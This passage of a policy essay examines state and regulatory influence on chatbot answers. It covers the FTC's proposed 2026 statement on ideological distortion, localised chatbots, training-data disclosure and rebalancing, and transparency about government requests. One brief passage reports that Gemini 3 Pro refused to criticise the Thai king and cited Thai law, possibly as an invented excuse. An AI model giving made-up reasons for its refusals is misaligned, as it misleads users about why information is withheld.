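The 2025 executive order said the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed to treat some slanted answers as deception. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies a ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. The statement targets "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question", as quoted in Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026).

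The FTC argues that consumers expect truthful answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers a model towards an ideological goal. The law firm Reed Smith quotes a passage suggesting that an adequate disclaimer could prevent the deception. In its announcement, the FTC also criticises Colorado's AI law, which it says appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output for ideological reasons, and argues that federal law overrides such state laws where the two conflict.

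The American advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that developers have no unaltered, truthful version of a model to return to, because post-training always involves choosing which answers to reward. This is a good objection to calling a whole model accurate or inaccurate, but a weaker one to judging a single answer, since the groups accept that individual facts in it can be right or wrong.

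Their constitutional argument is more relevant to state positions. They say the proposal would make the government an arbiter of truth, and that a future commission could use the same power against answers about vaccines or American history. The commission could also treat Washington's position on a foreign dispute as accurate. If it did so for the Golan Heights, a company that followed most other governments' view would risk a penalty.

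Other critics have narrower objections. The NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that the FTC wrongly treats efforts to reduce discrimination as making a system less accurate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state AI laws raise free speech problems, but wants the agency to be restrained about its own authority. Calvert notes that all but one of the FTC's examples of distortion are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board measured refusals to criticise governments.

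The proposal would miss most of state media's influence because it concerns goals that a company pursues secretly. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) supports the proposal but criticises this omission. FDD asks the FTC to treat undisclosed foreign influence as potentially deceptive, encourage companies to keep records of their main data sources, and require a label on answers that rely heavily on an adversarial government's media.

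One advantage of FDD's label is that nobody has to decide whether the source is right. It could also help because few users check sources themselves. FDD cites a Pew Research Center finding that people clicked on a source cited in an AI search summary only 1% of the time. But a label reserved for adversaries would not cover the Hanover Institute, the website an American firm runs with Israeli government money. A rule that covered every government's media, including America's, would give readers more information and be easier to defend as neutral.

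The two commissioners both voted to request comments, which closed on 31 July 2026. The statement is still a proposal.

### Versions for one country

Developers have also built chatbots for particular countries. Most documented cases are separate national products, such as Russia's Alice and the services registered under China's content rules. The clearest example of an official viewpoint built into training data is a chatbot trained partly on Xi Jinping's political doctrine, which a research institute under China's internet regulator introduced in May 2024.

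A state can also build training data without dictating its content. The National Library of Norway publishes a large collection of Norwegian text for training language models, including newspapers, books and government documents. The collection gives developers more text in a small language, written by people who disagree with one another. Who assembled a collection matters less than whether the government also controlled what people could write.

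Online maps are an older example of a product that varies by country. Google Maps has shown Kashmir as part of India to users in India, and with dashed lines marking the dispute to users elsewhere. Indian law makes it a crime to publish a map that departs from the official borders. In 2025 Google also began to label one body of water as "Gulf of America" for users in the United States, as "Gulf of Mexico" for users in Mexico, and with both names for users in most other countries.

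This approach lets a company obey conflicting laws, but it means telling neighbours contradictory things. It is at least easy to inspect. Someone at the company chose each border, the choice applies to a known place, and anyone can compare the versions side by side. When a chatbot answers differently in different languages, usually none of this is true. The answer depends on the language rather than the location, so someone who asks in Russian from Berlin may get an answer shaped by Russian media. It can also change with the wording, and the developer may never have decided what it should be.

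A developer that wanted to localise a chatbot openly could copy the better feature of the map system by keeping a public list of the questions whose answers differ by country, with the reason for each difference. Giving Finnish parents the Finnish vaccination schedule would belong there, but an entry giving Russian users a lower death toll would be much harder to justify.

### Disclosing and rebalancing training data

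If developers disclosed their sources, outsiders could look for state media in the training data. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A list of websites would be easy to produce, but most of the state wording that Waight and colleagues found was not on sites they could identify as official or news sites. They could find it only because the dataset's full text was public.

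Releasing all the text would harm a company much more, since it would help competitors and could lead to copyright claims. As a compromise, the company could let independent researchers submit state media articles and receive only the number of matches on each subject. It would have to build and run the search, but not publish any training text. The counts would show how much state wording a model had learned from, though not how much that wording changed its answers.

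Rebalancing goes further by changing what the model learns. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages about a country's leaders, or 24%, repeat state wording. To reduce this to 10%, a developer could delete about 156 of those pages, leaving 84 out of 844, or add 1,400 independent pages, making it 240 out of 2,400. Deletion is much easier, but it removes information about what the government says. In a language with little free press, 1,400 independent pages may not exist.

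Giving every language the same amount of text would not solve this problem. A million extra pages in Turkmen would do little good if the same government controlled what their authors could write. Writing from abroad and translations could help, but exiles and foreign journalists have views of their own. The developer also has to choose the target share, and no neutral rule sets it at 10% or any other figure.

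### Answering through one language

A developer could remove a language gap by handling every question in a single language. The system would translate a Turkish question into English, answer it in English, and translate the answer back into Turkish. This needs no retraining, but it adds computing time and translation errors. It can also lose local knowledge, as happened when chatbots answered questions about Hindi news from English pages with different details.

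More seriously, consistency can hide an error. In this invented example, records name 100 victims of an airstrike. The table shows a model's answers before and after the change.

| Language of the question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's language | 40 | 60 |
| Victims' language | 100 | 60 |
| English | 60 | 60 |

The gap between the death tolls given in the attacker's language and the victims' language falls from 60 to zero. People who ask in the attacker's language get a better answer, but no one gets the correct answer any longer. If the developer had used the attacker's language internally, the gap would also be zero, and everyone would read that 40 people had died.

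The same thing can happen if a developer trains a model to give the same answer in every language, since that answer may come from whichever language has the most text. Mixing several countries' media during retrieval also made models' answers more consistent, but it didn't bring them closer to Wikipedia. Once the answers match, researchers also lose their simplest sign that the model's sources conflict. A developer that closes a language gap should publish the model's earlier answers and check the new ones against evidence, because the gap may have shrunk only because one country's account now reaches everyone.

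### Telling users about laws and requests

The Oversight Board recommends that companies tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. The notice should name the country and the restriction. This is easy when a filter blocks an answer because of a specific law, since the software that applies the filter can also display the reason.

The notice should not come from the model, because its explanations of its behaviour are unreliable. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the king and cited Thai law, nobody outside Google could tell whether a rule existed or the model had generated a plausible excuse.

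If censorship shaped the training text, the system has no record of any rule to report. A general warning on every answer about China would be accurate, but users would soon ignore it. The Board therefore also wants companies to check for unintended copying of speech restrictions at every stage, from selecting data to testing the finished product, and to share the results with businesses that build on their models. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a member of the Board, suggests that inadequate checks may explain many of the refusals better than deliberate censorship does.

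The Board's other main proposal is for companies to publish government requests that affect a model's answers, and how they responded. Search and social media companies have done this for years with requests to remove content. The main drawbacks are the need for legal review and the risk of angering a government, and some laws may forbid a company to reveal a request. The Board also wants companies to publish in advance how they will respond to demands that conflict with international human rights law, which could make it harder for them to give in quietly.

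A list of requests would still miss pressure that doesn't come as a request. A Chinese developer that trains its model to pass the regulator's test may never be asked to change a particular answer. An American company might soften its model's answers to win a federal contract without anyone asking it to. Companies would have to report changes made to satisfy laws, licences and purchasing rules as well as individual requests, including changes made for their own government.
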